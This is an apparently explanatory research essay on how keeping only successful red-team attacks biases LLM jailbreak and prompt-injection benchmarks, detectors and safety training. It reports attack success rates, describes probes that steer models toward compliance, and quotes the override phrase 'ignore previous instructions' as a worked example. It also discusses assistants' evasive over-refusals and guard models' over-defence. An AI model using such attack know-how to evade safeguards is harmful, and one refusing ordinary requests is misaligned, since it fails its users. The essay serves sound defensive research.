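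Strong filters also made rankings unstable. On one test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores so close together, a few items could change the order. Human annotators also agreed least on the items that survived filtering. In a red-team benchmark, the equivalent items would be attacks that only some judges count as successes. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the set is.

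The Gray Swan benchmarks give a later model an advantage over a contest model, because none of the attacks in the set were chosen for having beaten the later model. In the Arena, this advantage is too small to explain the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45% and Gemini 3 Pro at 16%, since the attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro barely affect its score. The advantage could matter a great deal in a comparison between Opus 4.5 and a successor, where the scores are a few per cent or less.

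### Old attacks and newer models

Scores on a fixed set of attacks tend to improve over time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers broke the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives 0.1% for one attempt on ART and close to zero for 100. The drop is very large, but the later test used 19 scenarios, so the two results may not cover the same items.

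TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported in August 2026 that a new benchmark had replaced ART because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that its makers describe as highly transferable, which suggests that attacks were again selected for success. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

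Newer models may be more robust, or they may have learned to resist only these attacks and others much like them. Results from Nie and colleagues show that testing on only one set of attacks can overstate a model's improvement. When they added the first round's training examples to BERT's training data, its score on the first round's test rose from 0% to 44.2%. On the third round's test, which people had written against a stronger model, its score rose only from 28.8% to 29.3%.

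The same could happen with the Arena's attacks. Gray Swan shared the attacks on Claude and open-weight models with Anthropic, and these make up 48% of the benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues don't say whether any laboratory trained on them. Doing so would be a sensible way to fix known flaws, but the attacks would then no longer be an unseen test. A fairer score for a later Claude model would count only the other 52%, and even those may resemble attacks that Anthropic received.

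Fresh attacks on the new model would help show which explanation is right. If the model resists both the old set and new attacks that skilled people develop against it, its improvement is general. In one report, Anthropic lists results on ART next to tests with adaptive attackers, which change their attacks in response to the model. Gray Swan plans to rerun its contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

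Old benchmarks remain somewhat useful for training. *Beat the AI* (2020) collected reading-comprehension questions against three progressively stronger models and found that strong models could still learn from questions written to fool a weak one.

### Human jailbreaks as a test set

MHJ, Scale AI's collection of successful human jailbreaks, has also become a test set. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran its 537 conversations on five models as a baseline. With one try each and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the success rate ranged from 5% on a small DeepSeek model to 70% on GPT-4.1 mini. With ten tries it ranged from 26% to 83%.

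These rates probably understate how often the same red-teamers could succeed against the five models. A human attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, but the attacker's messages in a stored conversation are fixed. If the new model answers differently at the second turn, the third message may no longer make sense.

Song and colleagues built a set of 10,389 conversations by generating attacks, keeping those that worked across a panel of models and judges, rewriting borderline cases and discarding the rest. They present the set's higher success rates as a sign of quality. With Llama Guard as the judge, the set had a success rate of 83% on the DeepSeek model, compared with 29% for MHJ. But Llama Guard had also helped select the attacks, and in a human check it wrongly flagged 60% of the DeepSeek model's harmless replies. When the judge was GPT-4o mini, which had also helped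 select the attacks, the set's success rate on the same model was 27%.

A high success rate is an odd goal for a benchmark, because curators can always raise it by discarding more of the failed attacks. If every attack succeeded against every model, the benchmark would have a perfect success rate but would show no differences between models.

### Selecting on some models and testing on others

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran existing attack programs on four small "development" models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then kept the 500 prompts that broke the most development models and tested them on models not used in the selection.

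Because they also had the rest of the pool, they could compare the selected prompts with 500 drawn from it at random. In the single-turn version, on ten held-out models, the results were:

| How they chose the 500 prompts | Average ASR | Pairs of models told apart | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

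Two models are "told apart" if the 95% intervals for their success rates do not overlap. Selecting purely on success raised the average by almost 29 points, but it left fewer models that could be told apart and dropped 45 of the 200 requests. Taking the best prompts for each request raised the average by less, but recovered most of the lost requests and distinctions between models.

The 29 points are good evidence that selection can find attacks that are strong in general. If the selected prompts had beaten the development models through luck or quirks of those models, they would have done no better than random prompts on the held-out models.

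Zhang and colleagues also looked for bias from the development models. They removed the Llama models from the development group, rebuilt the benchmark and retested two other Llama models, then did the same for Gemma. All four success rates fell, by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and one model moved up a place in the ranking. They conclude there is no sign of significant bias. Bias would produce such falls, but using fewer development models also makes the prompts weaker in general, so some fall was likely anyway.

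Rankings were fairly stable too. Rebuilding the benchmark without any of its original prompts changed the order of only about four of the 45 pairs of models. This is a stronger check than either Gray Swan benchmark has had, although the development models were all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Claims that such a benchmark can carry

Success-only benchmarks are popular for good reasons. They are cheap to run. The ART transfer experiments cost about $1,000, while the contest's prizes alone came to $171,800. Every model gets the same items, so none faces more skilful attackers than another. The items are also concentrated on real weaknesses. At Opus's contest rate, 2,679 ordinary attempts would yield about 13 successes to study, whereas the benchmark yielded about 67.

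These benchmarks are most clearly useful for regression testing, which means checking that a fixed flaw stays fixed. A developer can rerun the old attacks on every new version, trying each one several times because the model's replies vary. If an attack works again, the flaw is back, and the developer can tell this without knowing how many failed attempts came before the original success.

Such a benchmark can also support the claim that one model resists these attacks better than another. The claim is strongest when none of the attacks came from either model, neither model's developer trained on them, and the same judge scored both models. If any of these conditions is not met, the benchmark's developer can report scores by source, as Dziemian and colleagues did, so that readers can exclude attacks that favour one model.

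A low score is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has written yet. In the Arena, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. If a new model resisted all 2,679 attacks, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 0.1%, assuming the attacks were independent. The test would give no upper limit for attacks designed to beat that model.

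No one can convert a score on a benchmark built only from successful attacks back into a success rate per attempt. The Arena's multipliers of five and six are known only because Gray Swan kept the failed attempts, and they would differ for another contest, another limit per scenario or a later model.

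## Detection classifiers trained without failed attacks

Developers also use red-team logs to train classifiers that check text for problems while a system is running. People use the term "jailbreak detection" for three different tasks, and a failed attack has a different role in each.

Suppose a user tries to get help with a phishing email by wrapping the request in a role-play, and the chatbot refuses. The user's message is a positive example for a classifier that detects attacks, but a negative example for one that predicts whether an attack will work. For a classifier that detects harmful replies, the example is the chatbot's refusal, which is negative because it is harmless.

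### What each task loses

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) lets its blocking classifier label an unsuccessful jailbreak either way, since missing one does no direct harm. That makes sense for stopping harmful replies one at a time, but failed attempts can also give warning of a successful one. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a detector catches only 20% of the failures. Each attempt then has a 0.98 × 0.20 = 19.6% chance of being a caught failure, so a persistent attacker has a 19.6/(19.6 + 2) = 91% chance of triggering an alert before succeeding. The real figure would be lower, because an attacker whose style escapes the detector once will probably escape it again. Still, a developer who trains only on successes loses examples of the clumsy attempts that usually come first.

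A classifier that predicts success loses everything, because it has nothing to compare the successes with.

Failed attacks give a reply classifier examples of harmful requests with harmless replies. Without such pairs, every harmful request in the training data comes with a harmful reply, and the classifier can do well by using only the request. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models, which are classifiers that check requests and replies for safety, rely on the request in this way. They paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and had the guards judge the reply. With the unsafe request, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. It rose by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging requests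 and replies. Some guards therefore rely on the request, but the test doesn't show whether a lack of refusals in their training data is the reason.

### Successes mixed with ordinary traffic

If every example in a dataset is a success, a classifier can get a perfect score by labeling everything a success. Developers therefore add ordinary messages as negative examples. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) combined 1,580 known jailbreaks with 15,505 other prompts. Most of the jailbreaks came from a public collection that they describe as proven effective.

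Such a classifier learns how much more common a feature x, such as a phrase, is in successful attacks than in ordinary messages. This ratio has two parts:

P(x | success) / P(x | ordinary) = [P(success | x) / P(success)] × [P(x | attack) / P(x | ordinary)]

The success rates on the right are for attacks only. The classifier learns only the product of the two brackets, the first of which shows whether attacks with the feature work better than average, and the second whether the feature is more common in attacks than in normal messages.

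Suppose the phrase "ignore previous instructions" appears in 20% of all attacks, 10% of successful attacks and 0.1% of ordinary messages. The phrase is 200 times as common in attacks as in ordinary messages, but attacks with it succeed half as often as average. Multiplying 200 by 0.5 gives 100, so a classifier trained only on successful attacks and ordinary messages treats the phrase as strong evidence of an attack. That is right for detection, but someone who reads the score as a chance of success will wrongly conclude that the phrase helps attackers.

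Galinkin and Sablotny's best classifier missed 22% of the jailbreaks in their own test set and flagged 0.9% of the other prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. ToxicChat may contain more of the clumsy attempts that a collection of proven jailbreaks leaves out. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Another classifier trained on the same prompts missed 30% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks, though it flagged more harmless messages.

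A defender who has no log of attack outcomes can generate outcomes by testing suspected jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers them. They compared the monitor with a classifier that they retrained regularly on its own labels. When each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the classifier missed 0.2%. However, the monitor caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed.

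### Successes with a random sample of failures

A team needs records of failed attacks to predict which attacks will succeed, but it doesn't need all of them. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied the same problem with data on war. They had 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 were of pairs at war. They recommend keeping all the war records and a random sample of the peaceful ones, then correcting for the sampling.

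The correction is simple for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model assumes that

ln(odds of success) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the attempt and each β is that feature's weight. The intercept, α, sets the general level.

*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) gives a short derivation of the correction. Suppose a team keeps every success and a random fraction s of the failures. Among attempts with any particular features, this leaves the number of successes unchanged and multiplies the number of failures by s. The odds of success in the sample are therefore the true odds divided by s, and their logarithm is too high by ln(1/s). This amount is the same for every attempt, so it goes entirely into α and the weights need no correction.

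King and Zeng write the amount to subtract from the intercept as

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of successes among all attempts and ȳ is their share in the training set. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, τ was 3.2%. For a half-and-half training set, ȳ is 50% and the second factor is 1, so the correction is ln(0.968/0.032), or about 3.4. To build this set, the organisers would keep all 8,648 successes and about one in 30 of the 262,940 failures.

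A shift of 3.4 in the log-odds lowers the classifier's uncorrected estimate of an attempt's chance of success from 50% to a true value of 3.2%, from 90% to 23%, or from 99% to 77%. The correction does not change the order of the attempts, so a team that only wants to rank them can skip it. Calculating true probabilities requires τ, so the team must at least have counted its attempts.

King and Zeng advise that collecting more than two to five non-events per event is seldom worthwhile, unless it takes no money or effort. For the Arena, that would be about 17,000 to 43,000 failures.

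### When the correction fails

Within each class, the sampling must not depend on the features. A successful role-play attack must be as likely to enter the dataset as any other successful attack, and likewise for failures. King and Zeng give the example of a study that breaks this rule by taking its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole US population. The two groups also differ in how inclined they are to see a doctor, and researchers could mistake this difference for a cause of cancer.

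A red-team contest that stores only submissions still has failures to train on, but only those that looked promising enough for attackers to submit. In the Arena, for example, judges rejected about 59,000 submissions. A classifier trained on such data can estimate which submissions will pass the judges. However, a feature that makes failed attempts look promising to attackers will seem less useful than it is, because failures with that feature are overrepresented.

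Selection among the successes causes the same problem. The Arena benchmark's limit of nine attacks per model and scenario kept about 73% of the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 and 21% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining these attacks with a random sample of all failures would make the estimated odds of breaking Opus relative to Gemini about 3.5 times too high.

A team can correct for uneven sampling if it knows the rates. If it kept one in ten failed role-play attacks and one in 100 failed encoding attacks, it can subtract ln 10 from the log-odds of success for role-play attacks and ln 100 from the log-odds for encoding attacks. If it didn't record these rates, it would overestimate the odds of success for encoding attacks relative to role-play attacks by a factor of ten.

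Fithian and Hastie use this freedom to keep the most informative records. They first train a rough model, then keep each record with a probability equal to the model's error on it. If the rough model predicted a 60% chance of success for an attack that failed, they keep that record with 60% probability; if it predicted 0.1%, they keep it with 0.1% probability. If the logistic model is correct and the rough model is good, the variance of the final estimates is only twice that from the full dataset, even when the sample is a tiny fraction of it.

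The intercept correction also relies on the model having the right form. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A simple model without this interaction, fitted to the full population, estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the same model estimates about 0.44, because the sampling gives more influence to people without a family history. An attack technique that works on one target model and backfires on another could produce the same reversal. Weighting the sampled failures is less sensitive to this problem, though *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) finds it less precise than the intercept correction when the model has the right form.

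### Predicting success from 10,800 attempts

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, kept both successful and failed attempts. They put 300 harmful requests to five open-weight models, each in its original wording and in versions produced by 35 attack methods. An automatic judge labelled each of the resulting 10,800 attempts per model as a success or a failure. Because every method was paired with every request, the effect of the method can be separated from the difficulty of the request.

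They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the attack will succeed. Successful attacks made up half of the training and test sets, although the attacks' real success rates ranged from 4.8% to 35.9% across the models.

The table covers the simplest probes, which use logistic regression. The precision of the predicted successes on the half-and-half test is calculated from the published error counts. The last precision column shows what it would be at each model's real success rate if the error rates stayed the same.

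| Model | Real success rate | Accuracy, known attack types | Precision, half-and-half test | Precision at real rate | Mean accuracy, unseen attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83% | 83% | 18% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77% | 78% | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81% | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89% | 87% | 79% | 79% |

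The probes learned some of what distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 17% of the failed ones. But with its threshold unchanged, about two thirds of its alarms on a full log would be false. The intercept correction would reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more successful attacks.

Kirch and colleagues also tested whether what the probes detected causes attacks to succeed. Using slightly more complex probes, they pushed the models' internal states in the direction associated with success, which raised average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%. Pushing the other way lowered it to about 5%. These directions come from the contrast between attacks that worked and attacks that didn't, so the researchers could not have found them from successful attacks alone.

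The probes carried over poorly to new kinds of attack. Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful attack types in turn, trained probes on the rest and tested them on the held-out type. Average accuracy was 64% or less for every model except Ministral, which lacks explicit safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, but allow that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not detect.

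Accuracy may be misleading here. Each held-out test apparently used all 300 requests, with successes at their natural rate. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 14% of the time, so labeling every attempt a failure would have been correct at least 86% of the time, well above the probe's 64%. Probes trained on equal numbers of successes and failures predict too many successes, which alone would lower their accuracy. Some may still have ranked the new attacks sensibly. A measure of ranking, or a test after the intercept correction, would show how much of the low accuracy came from the training mix.

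Classifiers that separate attacks from ordinary messages seem to transfer better. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, also held out one jailbreak type at a time, but used normal prompts as negatives. Their classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the attacks in each unseen type, with the lowest rate for ethical appeals, the type least like the others. The two studies used different data and classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the two-part formula, in which attacks may share a style that sets them apart from normal use while succeeding for different reasons.

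Some datasets record how far a failed attack got. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public Microsoft contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send a message. It gives each attempt up to six labels, including whether the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, whether it called the sending tool and whether the destination was correct. Only 0.8% of attempts in one phase of the contest and 0.3% in the other fully succeeded. A classifier trained only on full success or failure could therefore be more than 99% accurate by always predicting failure, but the intermediate labels give it much more to learn from than the few successes.

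### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Attack detectors also flag harmless prompts, an error researchers call over-defence. For example, a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a code warning may set off a detector that has learned to associate "ignore" with prompt injection.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, which tests whether detectors flag harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. They compared word frequencies in injection attacks and ordinary text, then used a language model and three human raters to select the words most typical of attacks. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words. Four open-source injection detectors each flagged more than 40% of the sentences as attacks.

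Lek and colleagues ran the test in 2026 on eight general-purpose guard models, which screen for many kinds of unsafe content rather than specifically for injections. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences each model flagged.

| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
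| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the guards flagged more sentences as the trigger words accumulated, but the counts are small. Granite Guardian's 10.6% is 12 of 113 sentences (95% interval about 6% to 18%), and every other guard flagged four or fewer in any column. A guard that seldom flags anything can also get a perfect score. Two of the three ShieldGemma versions had the lowest average scores for classifying unsafe text among the 13 models in the study's main comparison.

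*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how over-defence arises in a logistic regression on word frequencies, a detector simple enough to inspect. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines", "directives" and "hidden" have large positive weights. The detector assigned an 85% probability of injection to a request for help writing a system prompt (the standing instructions for a chatbot) that would resist attacks. Two neural-network detectors in the study also flagged harmless text, though the reasons are harder to trace.

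Over-defence shows that these detectors learned a shortcut from unrepresentative data. They came to treat a word as a sign of attack because it was common in attacks and rare in the harmless training examples. This does not show that discarding failed attacks caused the problem. A failed attack is still a positive example for an attack detector, so adding failures could strengthen the shortcut. In the earlier example, "ignore previous instructions" was 100 times as common in successful attacks as in ordinary messages, and 200 times as common when failed attacks were included.

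The remedies researchers have tried add harmless text to the training data. Li and Liu ran a detector on each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens and retrained the detector with them. The retrained detector, InjecGuard, classified 87% of the NotInject sentences correctly.

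Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, placed trigger words in harmless requests to assistants for shopping, travel and other subjects. PromptGuard, an existing detector, flagged every harmless request in four of the six subjects. Kholkar and Ahuja then trained new detectors for three subjects on similar harmless requests and matching attacks. These detectors flagged at most about 2% of the harmless requests and missed almost no attacks. Because the training added both kinds of example, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. The new detectors scored lower on NotInject, at 79%, so part of the improvement was specific to text like their training data.

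### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared the same classifier trained with and without failed attempts. Anyone with a full log as large as the Arena's could run this comparison.

Researchers could train three versions of an attack classifier with the same ordinary messages as negatives. The positives would be 8,000 successful attacks in one version, 8,000 attempts chosen at random in another, and 4,000 successes with 4,000 failures in the last. Each version has the same number of positives because one might otherwise do better only from having more examples. At the Arena's success rate, the random version would contain only about 250 successes, so it might be worse at catching successful attacks, which matter most.

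The test data should come from attackers and scenarios that are not in the training data. Otherwise, a classifier that had seen some of the Arena's 63 near-identical successes would easily recognise the others. Researchers should set each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless messages, then compare how many successes and failures it catches and how many attempts a typical attacker makes before the first alert. They should also report false alarms on harmless text that contains trigger words. If the version trained only on successes did as well on all of these measures, discarding failures would have harmed the attack detector little.

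To study success prediction, the researchers could train three classifiers on the same successes, each with different negatives (a random sample of failures, rejected submissions or ordinary messages). They would test all three on a complete log with its natural success rate. For reply detection, they could train one classifier with refusals to harmful requests and one without, then compare them by repeating Lek and colleagues' test with matched pairs. A large gap between the two would be direct evidence that missing failures teach a classifier to judge the request instead of the reply.

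## Safety training on selected conversations

Developers also use red-team conversations to train the attacked model. The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. A failed attack may already pair a harmful request with a reply the developer is happy with, but for a successful attack someone has to write or generate a better reply.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with the better one labeled. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used it to train a small model, Phi-4-mini, against an attacker model that was also learning. Successful attacks became pairs in which a short refusal was labeled better than the harmful answer, and failed attacks produced no pairs. Each of the three runs generated 36,864 attacks, of which 17% to 34% succeeded, so Phi-4-mini learned nothing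 directly from at least 24,000 attacks per run. Its own refusals in those conversations might have been useful examples, but Tava did not test this.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies to the logged requests and a judge scores them. This makes the old replies unnecessary, but an attack that always fails may still teach the model little. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several replies to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the replies get the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a harmful reply scores 0, and the model gives a harmful reply with probability p. The chance that a group of eight replies includes both kinds is

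1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 83% when p is 20%, but only 8% when p is 1%.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) graded refusals to try to get more out of refused requests. A harmful reply scored 0, and a refusal scored between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well the model explained the refusal and pointed the user to something constructive. The model already refused about half of the 1,600 training requests. A second stage of training then used the model's own refusals as example replies.

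### Continuing from the more harmful reply

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is the best-documented case of selection causing problems in safety training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Workers asking for ordinary help chose the more helpful reply, while red-teamers chose the more harmful one so that they could fully explore the model's weaknesses.

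These choices trained a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. It estimates the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B as

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The assistant then learned, through reinforcement learning, to write replies with high scores.

Many early versions of the assistant gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. To score well on a red-team prompt, the assistant only had to recognise a harmful request and say something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

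A better reply would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator". They say their data made this behavior very hard to learn because, beyond the first turn, it contained no guidance on what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might be like.

The problem was that conversations continued from the worse reply. The workers' labels were still usable, since picking the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one. Suppose each reply has a 50% chance of being good. If the conversation always continues from the worse of two, it continues from a good reply only when both are good, which is 25% of the time. The chance of three good replies in a row is then 1.6%, compared with 42% if it always continues from the better one. Most comparisons at later turns would therefore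 train the assistant on what to do after it has already given a bad reply.

Two other features of the data may have made good refusals scarcer. First, Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Workers may often have had only a weak preference between a curt refusal and a thoughtful one, since the two are about equally harmless, but a model would have learned the difference from such pairs. Second, about 42,000 of the 44,000 red-team comparisons came from the project's first model. Its later models, trained with human feedback, supplied 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team ones.

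Bai and colleagues partly fixed the exaggerated answers by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This makes an assistant less evasive but doesn't teach it what a good refusal looks like. They planned to collect new data in which workers choose the best reply, and they recommend that others do the same. But in early trials, some workers found it confusing to try to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, which often led to errors in the data.

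Bai and colleagues proposed clearer instructions. Another option would be to have the worker label the better reply and the software choose at random which reply to continue from.

### The other explanation for evasive answers

In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the evasive answers mainly to crowdworkers having rewarded them. An evasive reply is harmless, so a worker judging only harm has little reason to prefer a reply that engages with the request. They add in a footnote that asking workers to choose the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

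The two papers describe the old instruction differently. The main text of *Constitutional AI* says that workers chose the more harmless reply, but its footnote and the earlier paper say that they chose the more harmful one. Which instruction workers followed makes no difference to the labels, but it greatly affects how the conversations continued.

If the labels caused the evasion, developers could fix it by telling workers to prefer refusals that include an explanation. If the way the conversations continued caused it, relabelling the old ones would help less, because few of them show the assistant handling a harmful request well over several turns.

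The method in *Constitutional AI* could have fixed either problem. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a short list of written principles, and a model also chose the less harmful reply in each comparison. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was virtually never evasive. It had trained partly on requests from the earlier red-team conversations, so those conversations did not make evasion inevitable. This is some evidence that the labels were to blame. But the rewriting also gave the assistant thousands of examples of good replies to harmful requests, which were missing before, according to the first explanation.

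Neither paper reports an experiment that isolates one cause. Researchers would have to vary the labelling instruction separately from the choice of which reply to continue from. For now, both explanations are informed judgements by people who knew the data well, and both may be right.

### Attacks that the model already resists

The effects of selection can also build up over several rounds of training. If each round keeps only the attacks that succeed against the current model, an attack drops out of the data once the model learns to resist it, and later training may undo that resistance. Machine-learning researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

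Several recent training methods try to prevent old weaknesses from returning. *FORK* (2026) keeps every past version of its attacker, on the grounds that training against only the latest one can bring them back. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store attacks that succeed against the model and replay them later. But they remove an attack once the model handles it well enough, so the pool contains mostly attacks that the model still handles poorly.

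Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, measured what such a pool does. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with a pool of past successful attacks for the defender to practise on. The pool counts how often each attack succeeds (s) and fails (f) when replayed, and estimates its chance of success as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success, which gives an estimate of 67%. The pool drops an attack only if the estimate falls below 45% and the counts add up to more than two, so a single lucky refusal can't remove an attack. The counts also shrink by 10% each round, because old results are weaker evidence about a model that has changed since.

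Yu and colleagues then took 4,000 attacks saved around each of three points in training and ran them against the final defender. They did the same for a run without the pool.

| When the attacks were saved | Success against final defender, with pool | Success against final defender, without pool |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| Step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Step 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

Without the pool, the oldest attacks worked best, as would be expected if the defender was forgetting. However, each version ran only once and had its own attacker, so the two columns test different attacks. The defender may also never have learned to resist the old attacks. They had all beaten it at least once, and without the pool it may not have trained on them enough. Running the same attacks at several points during training would show whether the defender gained resistance and then lost it.

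All of these attacks had succeeded at some point, so the experiment can't show what happens to resistance against attacks that never worked, which a success-only log omits.

*CHASE* suggests that safety training may weaken a model's resistance to a type of attack missing from the training data. Its training data contained no translated attacks. On one test set, the original model already resisted these attacks well, but its average harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the rise to a slight weakening of safety across languages. The change is small and was measured on 100 requests, and the average score over all five types of attack absent from training fell by 43%.

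There is also evidence against forgetting. In *RvB* (2026), later versions of a guardrail did better than earlier ones against attacks from every round, including the oldest. The experiment had only four rounds, which may be too few for losses to build up.

An attacker that learns only from successful attacks can also make the data less varied. In Tava's runs, attacks on the same goal became more alike while more of them succeeded. The average distance between them fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Tava did not run a comparison with a different reward, but Yu and colleagues did. They sorted attacks into 120 combinations of topic and style and gave the attacker a bonus for trying rare ones, halved if the attack failed. By step 300, the saved attacks covered all 120 combinations with the bonus and 35% of them without it.

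The defender trained against the more varied attacker was also harder to jailbreak. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, was 6.8%, compared with 15.0% without the bonus. Both rates come from the judge that supplied the training reward, and two other judges gave about 26% instead of 6.8%. The result supports giving an attacker some credit for failed attempts, although it doesn't distinguish the effect of the half bonus from that of the full one.

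### The case for concentrating on successes

Successful attacks show where the model needs correcting. If a developer trained a model on randomly chosen attempts from a log like the Arena's, where only 3.2% succeeded, most of the training would be on attacks the model already resists. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company trains its browser agent by "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".

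Attacks can quickly lose their value for training. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender against a fixed set of prompt injections, and the injections' success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, leaving little for the defender to learn in the next six.

A developer can prioritize successful attacks without discarding the failed ones. The developer can train mostly on attacks that currently work, rerun a sample of the others each round, and return any that start to succeed to training. With GRPO, an attack that the model always resists has almost no effect on training, but it becomes informative again if the model starts failing to resist it. All of this requires a log that includes failed attacks.

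Nobody appears to have measured how large the sample of attacks that always failed needs to be. The direct test would be to train two models on the same successful attacks, include a sample of the failed ones in only one model's training data, and compare how well the two models resist similar attacks that neither has seen.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

Failed attacks are still harmful requests, so they can show a model how to refuse well but not when to comply. Like the guard models that flag harmless text, a chatbot can learn to react to a word or style instead of the harm.

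*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) produced this effect deliberately by training five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, the replies included an explicit refusal only when the request contained one particular word, such as "kill" or "steal". Each version then complied less often with harmless requests containing its word, while its compliance with other harmless requests barely changed.

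WildJailbreak (2024) addresses this by pairing its harmful requests with harmless ones, some of them written to look like jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues started with 15,000 of its harmful requests and 15,000 of its harmless ones, and had their attacker rewrite both kinds. The attacker was also credited with a success when the defender refused a harmless request. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 89.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are safe questions that sound unsafe, compared with 90.8% before training. The difference is only three or four requests out of 250.

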